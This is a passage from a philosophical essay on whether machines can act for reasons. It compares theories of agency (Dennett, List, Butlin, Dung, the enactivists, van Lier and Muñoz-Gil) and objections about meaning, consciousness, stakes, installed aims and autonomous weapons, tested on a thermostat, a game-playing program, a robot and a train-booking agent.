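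That answer depends on the copies having separate memories. If they share one, copy A's booking appears in the record that copy B reads. B then doesn't book the Town Hall and sends out invitations to the Riverside Hall, and the copies work like two hands of one agent. The number of agents therefore depends on whether each copy's actions enter the story that guides the other. If they exchange records only once an hour, there may be no exact number of agents, but an engineer can still find out what each copy took into account when booking.

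## Accounts of agency that do not require self-narration

On Velleman's theory, we tell whether a machine is an agent by looking for a story that guides what it does. Many philosophers would look instead at how well we can predict its behaviour by attributing goals to it, how it learned that behaviour, or whether it keeps itself in existence.

Four machines will serve to compare these criteria:

- a thermostat
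- a program that has learned to play a computer game from its score alone
- amended Gilbert, who tends to do what he has said he will do
- a language-model agent that books trains and has tools and a memory

Meeting a criterion for agency is not always enough for acting for reasons. Some of the criteria require only that a machine pursue goals.

### The intentional stance

Taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Someone could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code, but it is much quicker to assume that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes Dennett's definition of an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

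The game-player, Gilbert and the train-booking agent all qualify easily under Dennett's definition. The thermostat is the usual counterexample. If we say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is colder, we correctly predict that the heating will come on. Dennett has some reply, because his definition requires voluminous predictions and these are few. The thermostat only turns the heating on or off, and a description of its metal strip predicts this just as well.

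The philosopher Ned Block imagined a harder case for the intentional stance, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list its programmers wrote in advance. Nobody could build it because the list would be too long. But if it existed, we could predict its replies very well by treating it as an intelligent speaker, even though it doesn't weigh any reasons before replying. So the intentional stance doesn't separate a machine that acts for a reason from one whose behavior merely conforms to that reason.

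List suggests that successful prediction can be evidence of agency without being what agency consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Block's machine would then be a case where the evidence is misleading. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) doubts that existing systems pass even the more lenient test. She argues that current language models and game-playing systems cannot act intentionally because they have no mental states, either by the standards of interpretivists such as Dennett or by those of philosophers who require internal representations.

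### Choice among alternatives

List builds on the intentional stance to argue that AI systems can have free will. He thinks a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

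The second condition seems to rule out any program whose exact state determines what it does next. List answers that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose we describe Gilbert as having low batteries, a request for a book and two nearly equal bids. Ten exact states of his circuits might fit this description, with six leading to the closet and four to the library. The description leaves both outcomes open, even though each exact state allows only one. List thinks the possibilities required for free will need to exist only at the level where we talk about beliefs and goals. A tossed coin also has more than one possible outcome if we describe it only as a tossed coin, so it is mostly the other two conditions that must distinguish agents with free will from things like coins.

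A mental state causally controls a system's action only if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted the same way with it in similar circumstances. An engineer can test the train-booking agent for the first condition by changing its goal from the cheapest train to the fastest and seeing whether the booking changes. She can test for the second by rewording the customer's message and seeing whether the booking stays the same. If the agent picks a different train because the customer wrote "please", it fails the second test. List considers the objection that language models have no stable beliefs and merely produce statistically likely text. He replies that belief-like states could develop in a model because they help it predict text, and that whether they have done so is largely an empirical question.

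Chess computers are the most awkward case for List. A chess computer makes the move it scores highest, which looks like a choice among alternatives. List denies it free will because we can also describe it, without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns a next position to every board position. He says the same of the thermostat. But he concedes in a footnote that we may need the computer's scoring method to state this rule, in which case our description may still involve choice. His answer also makes whether a system has free will depend on what we can explain. If engineers discovered a simple mechanical explanation of everything the train-booking agent does, List would have to conclude that it had never had free will, however flexibly it behaved.

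List's conditions come closer to describing action for reasons than the intentional stance does, because they require beliefs and goals to make a difference to behaviour. But they do not rule out cases like Davidson's climber. If the climber's intention to let go always made him so nervous that he loosened his grip, he would meet both requirements for causal control without letting go intentionally.

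### Learning what an act is worth

The philosopher Patrick Butlin looks at how a system came to behave as it does. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and adjusts its estimates of how much reward each action leads to. One common method updates the estimate after every action:

new value = old value + *a* × (reward + *g* × best value available next − old value)

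Here *a* sets how quickly the program learns, and *g* makes later rewards count for slightly less than immediate ones. Take a constructed game in which the player picks up a key, which earns nothing, and then opens a door, which earns 10 points. If *a* is 0.5, *g* is 0.9, every value starts at zero and the program happens to do both things in each game, its estimates develop like this:

| Games played | Value of picking up the key | Value of opening the door |
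|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Very many | Almost 9 | Almost 10 |

A reinforcement learning program can come to value picking up a key that never earns a point, because of what it can do next. In supervised learning, engineers instead supply example inputs with the correct outputs, and the program learns to produce the right output for each input. Both kinds of program satisfy an older criterion for agency from the philosopher Fred Dretske, since both learn to produce different outputs in response to different inputs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because it makes a program sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs. Supervised learners, as Butlin puts it, merely get better at responding to individual inputs.

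By this criterion the game-player is an agent and the thermostat isn't. Gilbert qualifies only if he learns from the results of what he does, and Velleman never says whether he learns this way. The train-booking agent's language model learned to predict text by something like supervised learning, because the training text already contained the right next word. If its developers later rewarded it for completing multi-step tasks, an early step could gain value because of what it leads to, as the key did. So whether the train-booking agent qualifies depends on how its developers trained the model.

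One can object that an engineer could copy the game-player's final values into a new program that has never played. The two programs would play identically. If only the first is an agent, agency depends on a history that no longer affects behaviour. Butlin could answer that the copied values are still the product of learning, even though the learning happened in the first program.

None of this amounts to acting for a reason. When the game-player picks up the key, it uses a stored number and need not represent the door at all. Other systems use a model of their environment to search ahead. They represent what each action would lead to and how good the result would be, and choose accordingly. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) thinks we may reasonably call this acting for reasons.

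Psychologists distinguish the two kinds of control in animals by making a reward worthless after training and watching what the animal does. To run the same test in the game, engineers put two trained programs directly in front of the door. Opening it now loses 5 points, and both programs learn to leave it shut. The engineers then return both to the start. The program that relies on stored values still picks up the key, because the value it stored for doing so has not yet changed. The program that searches ahead finds that the key no longer leads to anything worth having, and leaves it. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that an agent must be able to model the outcomes of its possible actions, so only the second program would be an agent.

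Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that searching ahead isn't enough for acting for reasons. When someone reaches for a glass, the part of her brain that controls movement may compare several paths for her hand by predicting where each would end, which seems to be what Butlin requires. But she isn't aware of this comparison and can't reflect on it, and we wouldn't say she had a reason for choosing one path over another.

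### Agency by degrees

Dung thinks no single criterion can capture agency and proposes five dimensions, on each of which a system can score high or low.

- Goal-directedness: the system seeks or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation. At a higher level, it calculates which action has the best expected outcome.
- Autonomy: it starts its own activity. At a higher level, its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
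- Efficacy: it affects the world without needing someone else to carry out what it proposes.
- Planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, using what it has learned about means and ends.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons.

Dung holds that nothing is an agent without some goal-directedness, but that the other dimensions can vary independently. The game-player may plan well, but it has little efficacy because it acts only in a virtual world. A language model without tools has no efficacy, since it only writes text for others to act on. The thermostat seems to have a trace of goal-directedness, because it restores the temperature when somebody opens a window. Dung excludes pocket calculators because they don't keep seeking out or maintaining any state, but a thermostat does maintain one.

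He also considers a chatbot less autonomous because it does nothing until someone writes to it. List gives this less weight, comparing such a system to a hibernating animal, which is still an agent when it is awake.

For the fifth dimension, Dung describes two abilities that are together sufficient for acting for reasons. The system must have beliefs, which are informational states separate from its motives that it can combine and revise in light of new evidence. It must also be able to consider its reasons *as* reasons, and endorse or reject them. Dung leaves open whether anything could act for reasons without these abilities, as dogs and young children seem to. Gilbert comes close to meeting both conditions, though he may lack the concept of a reason. The train-booking agent can write a paragraph weighing its reasons, but this counts as reflection only if the weighing affects what the agent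 does.

People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, present a difficulty for Dung. He accepts that their very low efficacy diminishes their agency. But a person in this condition can decide what to tell her doctor and have excellent reasons for saying it. Efficacy seems to measure how much an agent can do, and having little of it doesn't make an agent less able to act for reasons. Lacking tools probably doesn't make a language model less able to act for reasons either, so giving it tools would not by itself bring it closer to having reasons.

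### Norms that come from the system itself

A very different account starts from living things. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined an agent by three conditions. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) restates these conditions and applies them to ChatGPT.

- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
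- Normativity: what it needs in order to continue determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself regulates its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms, and so is the source of what it does.

For accounts of agency that do not require self-narration, the standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because it constantly rebuilds its own membrane and chemistry, and it adjusts its movement to approach one and avoid the other. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient may benefit just as much from the movement, but it is not the patient's action because the nurse produces it.

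ChatGPT fails the first condition, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, because people and equipment outside it keep it running. It fails the second because its developers chose the errors and rewards that shaped it, and performing badly doesn't endanger it. They think it largely fails the third as well, since it only responds to prompts, although adding memory and planning makes a system more the source of its own behaviour. They also point out that ChatGPT doesn't notice its mistakes unless someone asks about them. That evidence has weakened, because newer models that write out long chains of reasoning often correct themselves unasked. But developers rewarded these models for correct answers, so the standard they correct themselves by still came from outside.

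The thermostat and the game-player fail for similar reasons. Gilbert does a little better, because he fetches the batteries that keep him running and starts trips on his own. However, he doesn't build or repair himself, and delivering library books doesn't help him survive.

A bacterium meets all three conditions without treating sugar as counting in favour of anything, so meeting them isn't sufficient for acting for reasons. The conditions might still be *necessary*. Hunger strikers seem to be a counterexample, because they act for a reason but against what their bodies need. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that people also have norms that come from the habits, interests and plans that make up their identities. For example, a philosopher tries to write good papers because doing so sustains his identity as a philosopher.

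This reply weakens the case against machines. An agent's notes can shape what it does, and what it does can produce new notes, so its habits might sustain themselves too. Barandiaran and Almendros stress that using ChatGPT leaves no trace in the trained network, but use can leave traces in an agent's notes. They would probably say that losing those notes would be no loss *to the agent*, which raises the separate question of whether a machine can have anything at stake.

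### A history and new goals

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a dividing line between agents and other systems that doesn't require life or consciousness. They begin from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. On their model, three factors always influence an agent's actions and goals:

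- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved as an individual
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of things it can do and can learn to do
- its environment

The agent's actions and goals must in turn change these factors, and the agent must be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may start trying to crack open everything it finds. A single-celled organism doesn't meet these conditions, because its reactions depend on what kind of organism it is and not on its individual experience. So on van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account, the bacterium that Barandiaran and his colleagues treat as a model agent is not an agent.

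Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that systems built on language models were not yet agents, but discussed two systems from 2023 that each had part of what was missing. Coscientist, built by Boiko and colleagues, used the language model GPT-4 to search the web, read manuals, run code and operate laboratory equipment. It could carry out chemical experiments from a short instruction, but it had a fixed set of tools and started afresh after each task. The generative agents of Park and colleagues were characters in a simulated town. Each kept a record of its experiences, periodically summarised what they showed about it, and planned its day accordingly. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, some changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model of agency inside the simulation, and that combining the two designs might produce an agent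 in the real world.

Many language-model agents now keep notes from one task to the next and write small programs to use as tools, so they have some history and a growing repertoire. It is less clear that they form new goals of their own. Even the party in the simulated town was a researcher's idea, though the guests' plans to attend were new.

People with severe amnesia pose a problem for this model. Someone who can't form new memories may still look out of the window and take an umbrella because it is raining. She acts for a reason, even though nothing she does today will become part of her accessible history. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could point to her older memories, which still guide her, though her actions no longer add to them. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model without added memory to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has this condition and relies on notes and photographs.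 They mean the comparison to show how little agency the language model has, but the hero acts for reasons throughout the film.

A machine could also meet the requirements without having any reasons. A cleaning robot might learn new movements, remember every collision and adopt the goal of visiting whatever it has bumped into most often. It would have a history, a growing repertoire and new goals that no other robot shares, but it would not treat anything as counting in favour of its visits.

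### The four machines compared

| Criterion | Thermostat | Game-player | Amended Gilbert | Train-booking agent | What meeting it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Behaving as if for reasons |
| Choice and control (List) | No | Doubtful, like the chess computer | Probably | If its goals reliably make the difference | Nearly acting for reasons |
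| Learned value of actions (Butlin) | No | Yes | Only if he learns | Depends on its training | Pursuing goals |
| Searching ahead (Butlin) | No | Only if it has a model of the game | Probably, since he foresees getting stuck | If its predictions guide its choices | Acting for reasons, though Dung disagrees |
| Five dimensions (Dung) | A trace of one | High on planning, low on efficacy | Some of most | Some of most | Acting for reasons only on the fifth |
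| Self-maintenance and own norms (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | No | Slightly | Slightly at most | Pursuing goals of its own |
| History and new goals (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil) | No | No, if its moves are fixed | Perhaps | Perhaps, with a memory and new tools | Pursuing goals as an individual |

A game-player that searches ahead is a serious rival to Gilbert as a candidate for acting on reasons. It has no story, but it acts on what its moves would lead to, whereas Gilbert acts on what would make sense of him. If a reason for an act is usually a fact about the good it would do, the game-player is the better candidate, at least if it can have ends of its own. Velleman can reply that shooting out a hand to catch a glass also involves calculating results, and nobody does that for a reason.

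Most of these criteria give a single verdict on a whole system, and many philosophers assume that an agent's goals and standards should form a consistent pattern. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, rejects this assumption even for human beings. He argues that people specialise narrowly in one way of life and later in another, with different standards for what counts as a reason. A trader who has judged everything by profit may retrain as a nurse and find that most of her old reasons no longer motivate her. On the usual view, this break looks like a defect in her agency, but Millgram thinks human agency is normally divided into such segments.

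If Millgram is right, a machine can still be an agent even if it applies one set of standards when selling tickets and another when handling complaints. But he distinguishes segmented agents from fragmented ones, which work at cross-purposes with themselves. An agent that books a train and cancels it a minute later, though nothing has changed, is fragmented.

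## Objections that a machine's reasons would not be its own

Many critics think a machine could satisfy most of these accounts of agency and still have no reasons of its own. They argue that its words mean something only to people, that it feels nothing, that it has nothing to lose, or that its aims belong to its builders.

### Words that mean something only to people

People can read the temperature from a thermometer that shows 22°C, but the thermometer doesn't believe anything about the room. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't *is* mistaken, because her thought is about a dog whether or not anybody interprets it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses these examples to explain two kinds of intentionality, which is the property of being about something. A thing has derived intentionality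 if it is about something only because people interpret it that way. It has intrinsic intentionality if its meaning doesn't depend on an interpreter. Keshet argues that language models have only the derived kind. Applied to a stated plan, the argument runs:

1. Writing "I will book the afternoon train" commits a system to booking it only if the sentence means something to the system itself.
2. A language model's sentences mean something only because people interpret them.
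3. So the sentence commits the system to nothing.
4. A system that can't commit itself to an act can't decide on it for reasons of its own.

The best-known defence of premise 2 is John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. His answers are excellent, but he doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything just by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols by their form.

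Functionalists, who think a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, reply that the man is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents, but they doubt that we can trust our intuitions about the room. They estimate that a person working by hand, at ten seconds per calculation and forty hours a week, would need about 500 million years to do what the language model GPT-3 does when it summarises an essay. Their estimate makes Searle's example weaker evidence that the whole system doesn't understand, though it doesn't show that the system does.

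Keshet replies to functionalists that two systems can produce the same outputs from the same inputs without having the same meaningful states. Functionalists agree, because they also consider what happens between input and output. They can therefore deny that Block's machine, which picks its replies from an enormous list, understands a conversation.

A more direct reply comes from theories on which a state's history gives it meaning. A frog snaps at small dark moving things because this fed its ancestors. On the theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, the state that sets off the snap therefore has the job of indicating food, and it misrepresents when the frog snaps at a lead pellet. Nobody has to interpret the frog. Semler discusses an attempt by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière to apply this idea to language models. They require two things of a meaningful state:

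- It carries information about something in the world. Training on text can provide this, because patterns in what people write reflect patterns in what they write about.
- Its history gives it a job that it can fail to do. Predicting the next word gives a model only a job concerning text, but developers who then reward true answers and penalise false ones give it a job concerning the world.

Semler doubts the second step, because raters reward what they *think* is true, and the model may only have acquired the job of pleasing them. This doubt has less force when the reward depends on the facts rather than a rater's opinion, as when developers reward a booking agent only if the railway's records show a ticket. She also points out that having a job doesn't guarantee having the best equipment for it. People would choke less if food and air had separate openings, but evolution didn't provide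 them. A model might likewise do its job through shortcuts, without forming representations of trains or tickets. This is a good reason to examine particular models, but it doesn't support a general claim that models' states can't have meaning.

Dennett goes further and denies that anything has intrinsic intentionality in the sense that critics need. He imagines an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and also accepts a similar Panamanian coin. Accepting that coin is an error in the United States, but it is correct if someone moves the machine to Panama to collect those coins, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks that natural selection gives human mental states their meaning in much the same way, by putting them to use.

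The dispute is mainly about premise 2, especially whether training can do for a machine what evolution and learning do for an animal. Keshet says that models are trained to predict human text and don't generate their own text during training. That is true of the first stage of training, but not of the later reinforcement learning that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on.

### Sampling and choosing

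Programs usually pick a language model's next words by sampling them at random according to probabilities that the model calculates, so the same request can produce different answers. Keshet argues that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not make anyone its author, even though the model may appear to be choosing between answers.

He is right, but sampling isn't essential to how these systems work. A program can always take the most probable continuation, and the system will then give the same answer every time. How the probabilities respond to the situation matters more. Suppose a model gives "I will book the evening train" a probability of 90%, and this falls to 1% when it receives a message that the evening train is cancelled. That fall isn't random, even if the final draw is, so it is the best candidate here for a response to a reason.

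Keshet would call it a statistical correlation. He says the same of models that write out their reasoning and compare several answers, arguing that they select answers by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and don't recognise reasons *as* reasons. But how a system acquired an ability doesn't settle what the ability is. A nurse may have learned from hundreds of cases that a certain rash usually means an infection, and she can still treat the rash as a reason to call a doctor.

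Keshet's remarks about ownership are harder to answer. A model may produce the claim that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no way to reconcile the two. A person who did this would have to withdraw one or explain the difference. Separate conversations usually share no memory, though, so a fairer test would use a single agent whose notes contain both claims. If it noticed the conflict, withdrew one claim and from then on acted on the other, it would be doing much of what Keshet means by repudiating a commitment.

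He also argues that language models can't be morally responsible, which is a stronger conclusion than the one at issue here. A two-year-old who hides a biscuit because her brother wants it acts for a reason, but nobody holds her morally responsible for it. So a machine might fail his test for responsibility and still act for reasons.

### Whether only a conscious being can have reasons

Many people think that nothing could count in favour of anything for a being that feels nothing. One form of the argument concerns how reasons move people:

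1. To act for a reason, an agent must feel its force.
2. Only conscious beings feel anything.
3. Machines are not conscious.
4. So machines do not act for reasons.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz defends a version of premise 1 for moral reasons, holding that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of the reasons that motivate it. Semler argues that this mistakes the usual human case for a requirement. People often follow their reasoning without feeling anything in particular, and sometimes they have to act against what they feel. She says that if we learned that someone made sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we wouldn't conclude that he was unresponsive to reasons.

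She makes the same point about the mental states behind any action. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich acts on the belief that Switzerland is a country, and holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard needn't feel like anything either. We can then imagine a being whose beliefs and desires are *all* of this kind.

The last step is open to doubt because every example concerns a conscious person. Even if some of her desires are unfelt, it may not be possible for all of them to be. Similarly, some banknotes are forgeries, but they couldn't all be, since a forgery has to imitate something genuine. The teacher also wants the marker only as a means of writing on the board, which she wants to do to share what she knows. Semler admits that if we keep asking what a desire is for, we may arrive at a feeling of fulfilment, though she doubts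 that this feeling is part of the desire. Someone who thinks desire requires consciousness can argue that unfelt desires matter only because they ultimately serve something felt.

A different argument concerns *normative* reasons, the considerations that favour an act, rather than what moves the agent. If it is right, a being without experiences can have no normative reasons, because nothing matters to it. Groups and firms are the obvious difficulty for this view. People say that a firm has a reason to close a factory because orders have fallen, but few of them think the firm feels anything.

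Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that this is not just a way of talking about the firm's members. They use cases like this one: a firm will build a depot only if demand will grow and the site is safe, and its three directors disagree.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the site safe? | Should the firm build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
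| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on each of the two considerations and let the results decide, the firm builds. Its reasons are that demand will grow and that the site is safe, but only one director accepts both claims, and most think the firm shouldn't build. So the firm's reasons for acting are not simply those of most of its members.

Someone who ties reasons to experience can reply that a firm's falling orders matter only because they affect owners, workers and customers, who have feelings. This is plausible, but the train-booking agent also serves people with feelings, the travellers, so on this view it could have reasons in the way that a firm does. The reply excludes only a machine that serves no conscious being, such as a robot that keeps delivering books after everyone has died.

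On a stricter view, a system can have reasons only if it contains conscious beings, as a firm does. Defenders of this view need to explain why it matters that these beings are inside the system, given that no director experiences being the firm. The disagreement about normative reasons is therefore over whether things have to matter to the system itself or only to someone it serves.

### Nothing at stake

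The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He was explaining why they didn't understand stories. To follow a tale about shame or folly, he thought, a reader has to care about who she is, and a computer doesn't. Philosophers in the enactive tradition, who explain minds by how living things sustain themselves, have a related argument:

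1. A fact can favour an act by a system only if some outcomes would be good or bad for that system.
2. Outcomes can be good or bad only for something that has to act to keep itself in existence.
3. Machines don't have to do this.
4. So nothing favours any act by a machine.

Barandiaran and Almendros defend premises 2 and 3. They say that a living thing is precarious, in that it will fall apart unless it does certain things, whereas a chatbot's hardware persists whatever it processes, even if it processes nothing. They accept that the chatbot's behaviour has the structure of purposeful behaviour, since it learned from texts that express people's purposes, but they think it does not care whether it achieves those purposes.

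An engineer could easily make premise 3 false. Suppose an agent has to pay for its own computing, earns a commission on each ticket it sells, and will be deleted when its money runs out. It then has to act to stay in existence. Yet few people would say that losing a commission is now bad for the agent.

An enactivist can answer that the agent still doesn't produce its own parts. Self-maintenance alone isn't enough for things to matter to a system, since a candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, and nothing is good or bad for a flame. Enactivists therefore also require the system to regulate its own behaviour. They still have to explain why things should matter to a bacterium that rebuilds its membrane but not to an agent that pays its bills.

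Premise 1 is more doubtful. A dying woman changes her will so that her grandson can go to university. His going is her reason for the change, even though it will happen only after her death and won't benefit her. Externalists such as Parfit can argue more generally that when a child is drowning, anyone able to rescue the child has a reason to do so, whatever the rescuer stands to gain. If that includes a robot with a rope, the robot has a reason to act even though nothing is good or bad for it.

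One might reply that the grandmother *cares* about her grandson. This is closer to Haugeland's complaint, which was that computers don't care, not that they have no needs. If caring consists in giving something lasting weight, noticing threats to it and giving up other things for its sake, a machine could care. Semler notes that if artificial agents had desires, they would also have well-being according to philosophers who think a life goes well when it satisfies the desires of the one who lives it. But if caring has to be felt, the argument from stakes depends on the argument from consciousness and adds little to it.

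### Aims that somebody else installed

Gilbert delivers books because his builders wanted a robot that delivers books. A critic can grant that he understands what he says, and even that he has something to lose, and still hold that he only carries out other people's purposes:

1. A consideration is an agent's own reason only if it bears on an aim that is the agent's own.
2. An aim is not an agent's own if somebody else installed it.
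3. Builders install all of a machine's basic aims.
4. So a machine has no reasons of its own.

The best support for premise 2 comes from cases about human beings. Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has worked hard for years because of values she developed herself. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values overnight and remove whatever would compete with them. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, is happy about it. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth isn't, although they now have the same values.

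Beth's brainwashers replaced her values and bypassed her ability to judge the new ones, but Gilbert had no earlier values to replace, so a later case of Mele's fits him better. A goddess named Diana, who knows everything about a deterministic world, assembles a fertilised egg so that the resulting man, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that, and he grows up, deliberates and acts as Diana planned. People disagree about whether he acts freely, and some see no relevant difference between him and anyone else in a deterministic world.

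Derk Pereboom uses a series of cases to argue that there is no such difference. In each of them, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

- Neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain so that he reasons selfishly.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
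- He is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next, so he concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last case either. Opponents can start instead from the claim that Plum is responsible in the last case, where he is an ordinary man, and reason back to the first.

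Both philosophers are concerned with freedom and responsibility, and their manipulated characters plainly act for reasons. Beth stays in the library until midnight because she thinks her paper is worth finishing. Plum kills for personal gain, and Pereboom stipulates that Plum's reasoning responds to reasons. So if an aim is "one's own" only when it has the right history, premise 1 is false of ordinary motivating reasons. If an aim is one's own whenever it guides one's thinking and one endorses it, premise 2 is false. The argument seems to work only if "own" means something different in each premise.

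A critic may still object that manipulation takes away something important, even if it leaves Beth with reasons. But human beings don't choose their first aims either. Parents teach children what to value before the children can object, sometimes for the parents' own benefit. A couple might have a child because they need help on the farm and bring her up to love farming. When she gets up at five to feed the cows, she does so for her own reasons. Dennett makes a similar point about evolution. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect his capsule while he is frozen for several centuries. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and adjust its plans, all for its owner's sake. Dennett argues that if this means the robot's aims are not its own, then human aims are not our own either, because human bodies evolved to preserve genes.

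Semler argues that upbringing differs from training because children, who also learn from praise and scolding, become able to criticise the principles they were taught as they grow up. She doesn't think systems trained on patterns in text and on human ratings can do this. Language models can write criticisms of their own principles, but it is less clear that these criticisms can change a model's later behaviour, because the trained network normally stays fixed until its developers change it. An agent that can rewrite its stored goals is closer to a grown child in this respect.

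Ongoing control also differs from past control. The farmer's daughter can move to the city, and her parents can't reach into her mind to stop her, but a company can change its agent's aims at any time. While the company leaves the aims alone, this power needn't prevent the agent from acting on them, just as the dean's ability to have Beth brainwashed again doesn't stop her from finishing tonight's paper. But if an operator selects each of Gilbert's announcements, the operator decides where Gilbert goes, and his narrative module does not.

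### Whether a machine could act for the right reasons

The most practical debate about machines and reasons concerns autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person making each decision. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that such weapons would be morally objectionable even if they chose targets as well as human soldiers do. One of their two objections is that no set of rules can capture moral judgement. The other can be put like this:

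1. Whoever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take some consideration to favour the act.
3. Machines can't take anything to favour an act.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines make these decisions.

To support premise 1, they describe a soldier who hates an ethnic group and enlists in a just war in order to kill its members, though he attacks only legitimate targets. Many people would object to sending him even if his conduct were faultless. A machine feels no hatred, so they also compare it with a sociopathic soldier, who isn't moved by moral reasons at all. They allow that other considerations can outweigh the objection, such as the weapons making far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

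Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. He thinks it is morally better to send weapons that can't act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. On his view, the argument of Purves and colleagues favours soldiers only if we imagine ideal soldiers. This challenges their practical conclusion but not premise 3. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also argues that the reasoning of Purves and colleagues is unsound. Even Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a weapon or a person kills a combatant.

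According to *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the argument has an incoherent presupposition. It is at least hard to say what the machine is supposed to be doing. If the weapon decides whom to kill, it presumably does so on some basis, and then it seems to have reasons, good or bad. If it doesn't decide, the people who designed and deployed it made the decision to kill, and they may have acted for the right reasons. Purves and colleagues need a case between these two, in which the machine selects a target without treating anything as a reason. A thermostat shows that such cases exist. But to show that every possible weapon would be like this, they need one of the more general arguments about meaning or consciousness.

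Some capacities that look like responsiveness to moral reasons would also be useful in a military robot. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that such a robot would have to distinguish combatants from non-combatants and would sometimes get this wrong, so it would need to interpret people's blame and respond to it appropriately. A robot that did this would meet part of the standard that Semler sets for moral agents, which must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities:

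- noticing morally relevant features of a situation
- treating them as reasons
- changing what one does because of them

For example, a man can walk home by a quick path, where he will injure someone, or by a slower one. He might notice that someone would be hurt without counting this against the quick path, or he might count it against the path and take it anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids people's feet cannot even notice, in her sense, that someone would be hurt, because it avoids feet exactly as it avoids table legs.

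Semler argues that a chatbot that refuses to write something sexist acts only *in accordance with* a moral reason. It avoids sexist text because the people who rated its answers in training ranked such text low, and it would have produced sexist text if they had ranked it high. She compares the chatbot with a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

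That comparison may be unfair to the chatbot. The man is thinking about the women's reaction as he decides, but the chatbot's raters are no longer there when it answers a customer. Their rankings explain how it came to avoid sexist text, but they may not explain what it responds to now. A woman who opposes bigotry might well have become a bigot if she had grown up among bigots, but this doesn't show that she really opposes it to please her parents. To find out what the chatbot responds to, researchers would have to look at cases where the raters' preferences conflict with the moral reasons.

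Semler's evidence about moral understanding comes from models released up to 2024. In one experiment she cites, language models often abandoned correct answers when a user pushed back with a bad argument. Such results can change from one model to the next. She says that a future machine could be a moral agent, even without consciousness. Until then, she holds, it is wrong to leave moral decisions to machines, even when their outputs are reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

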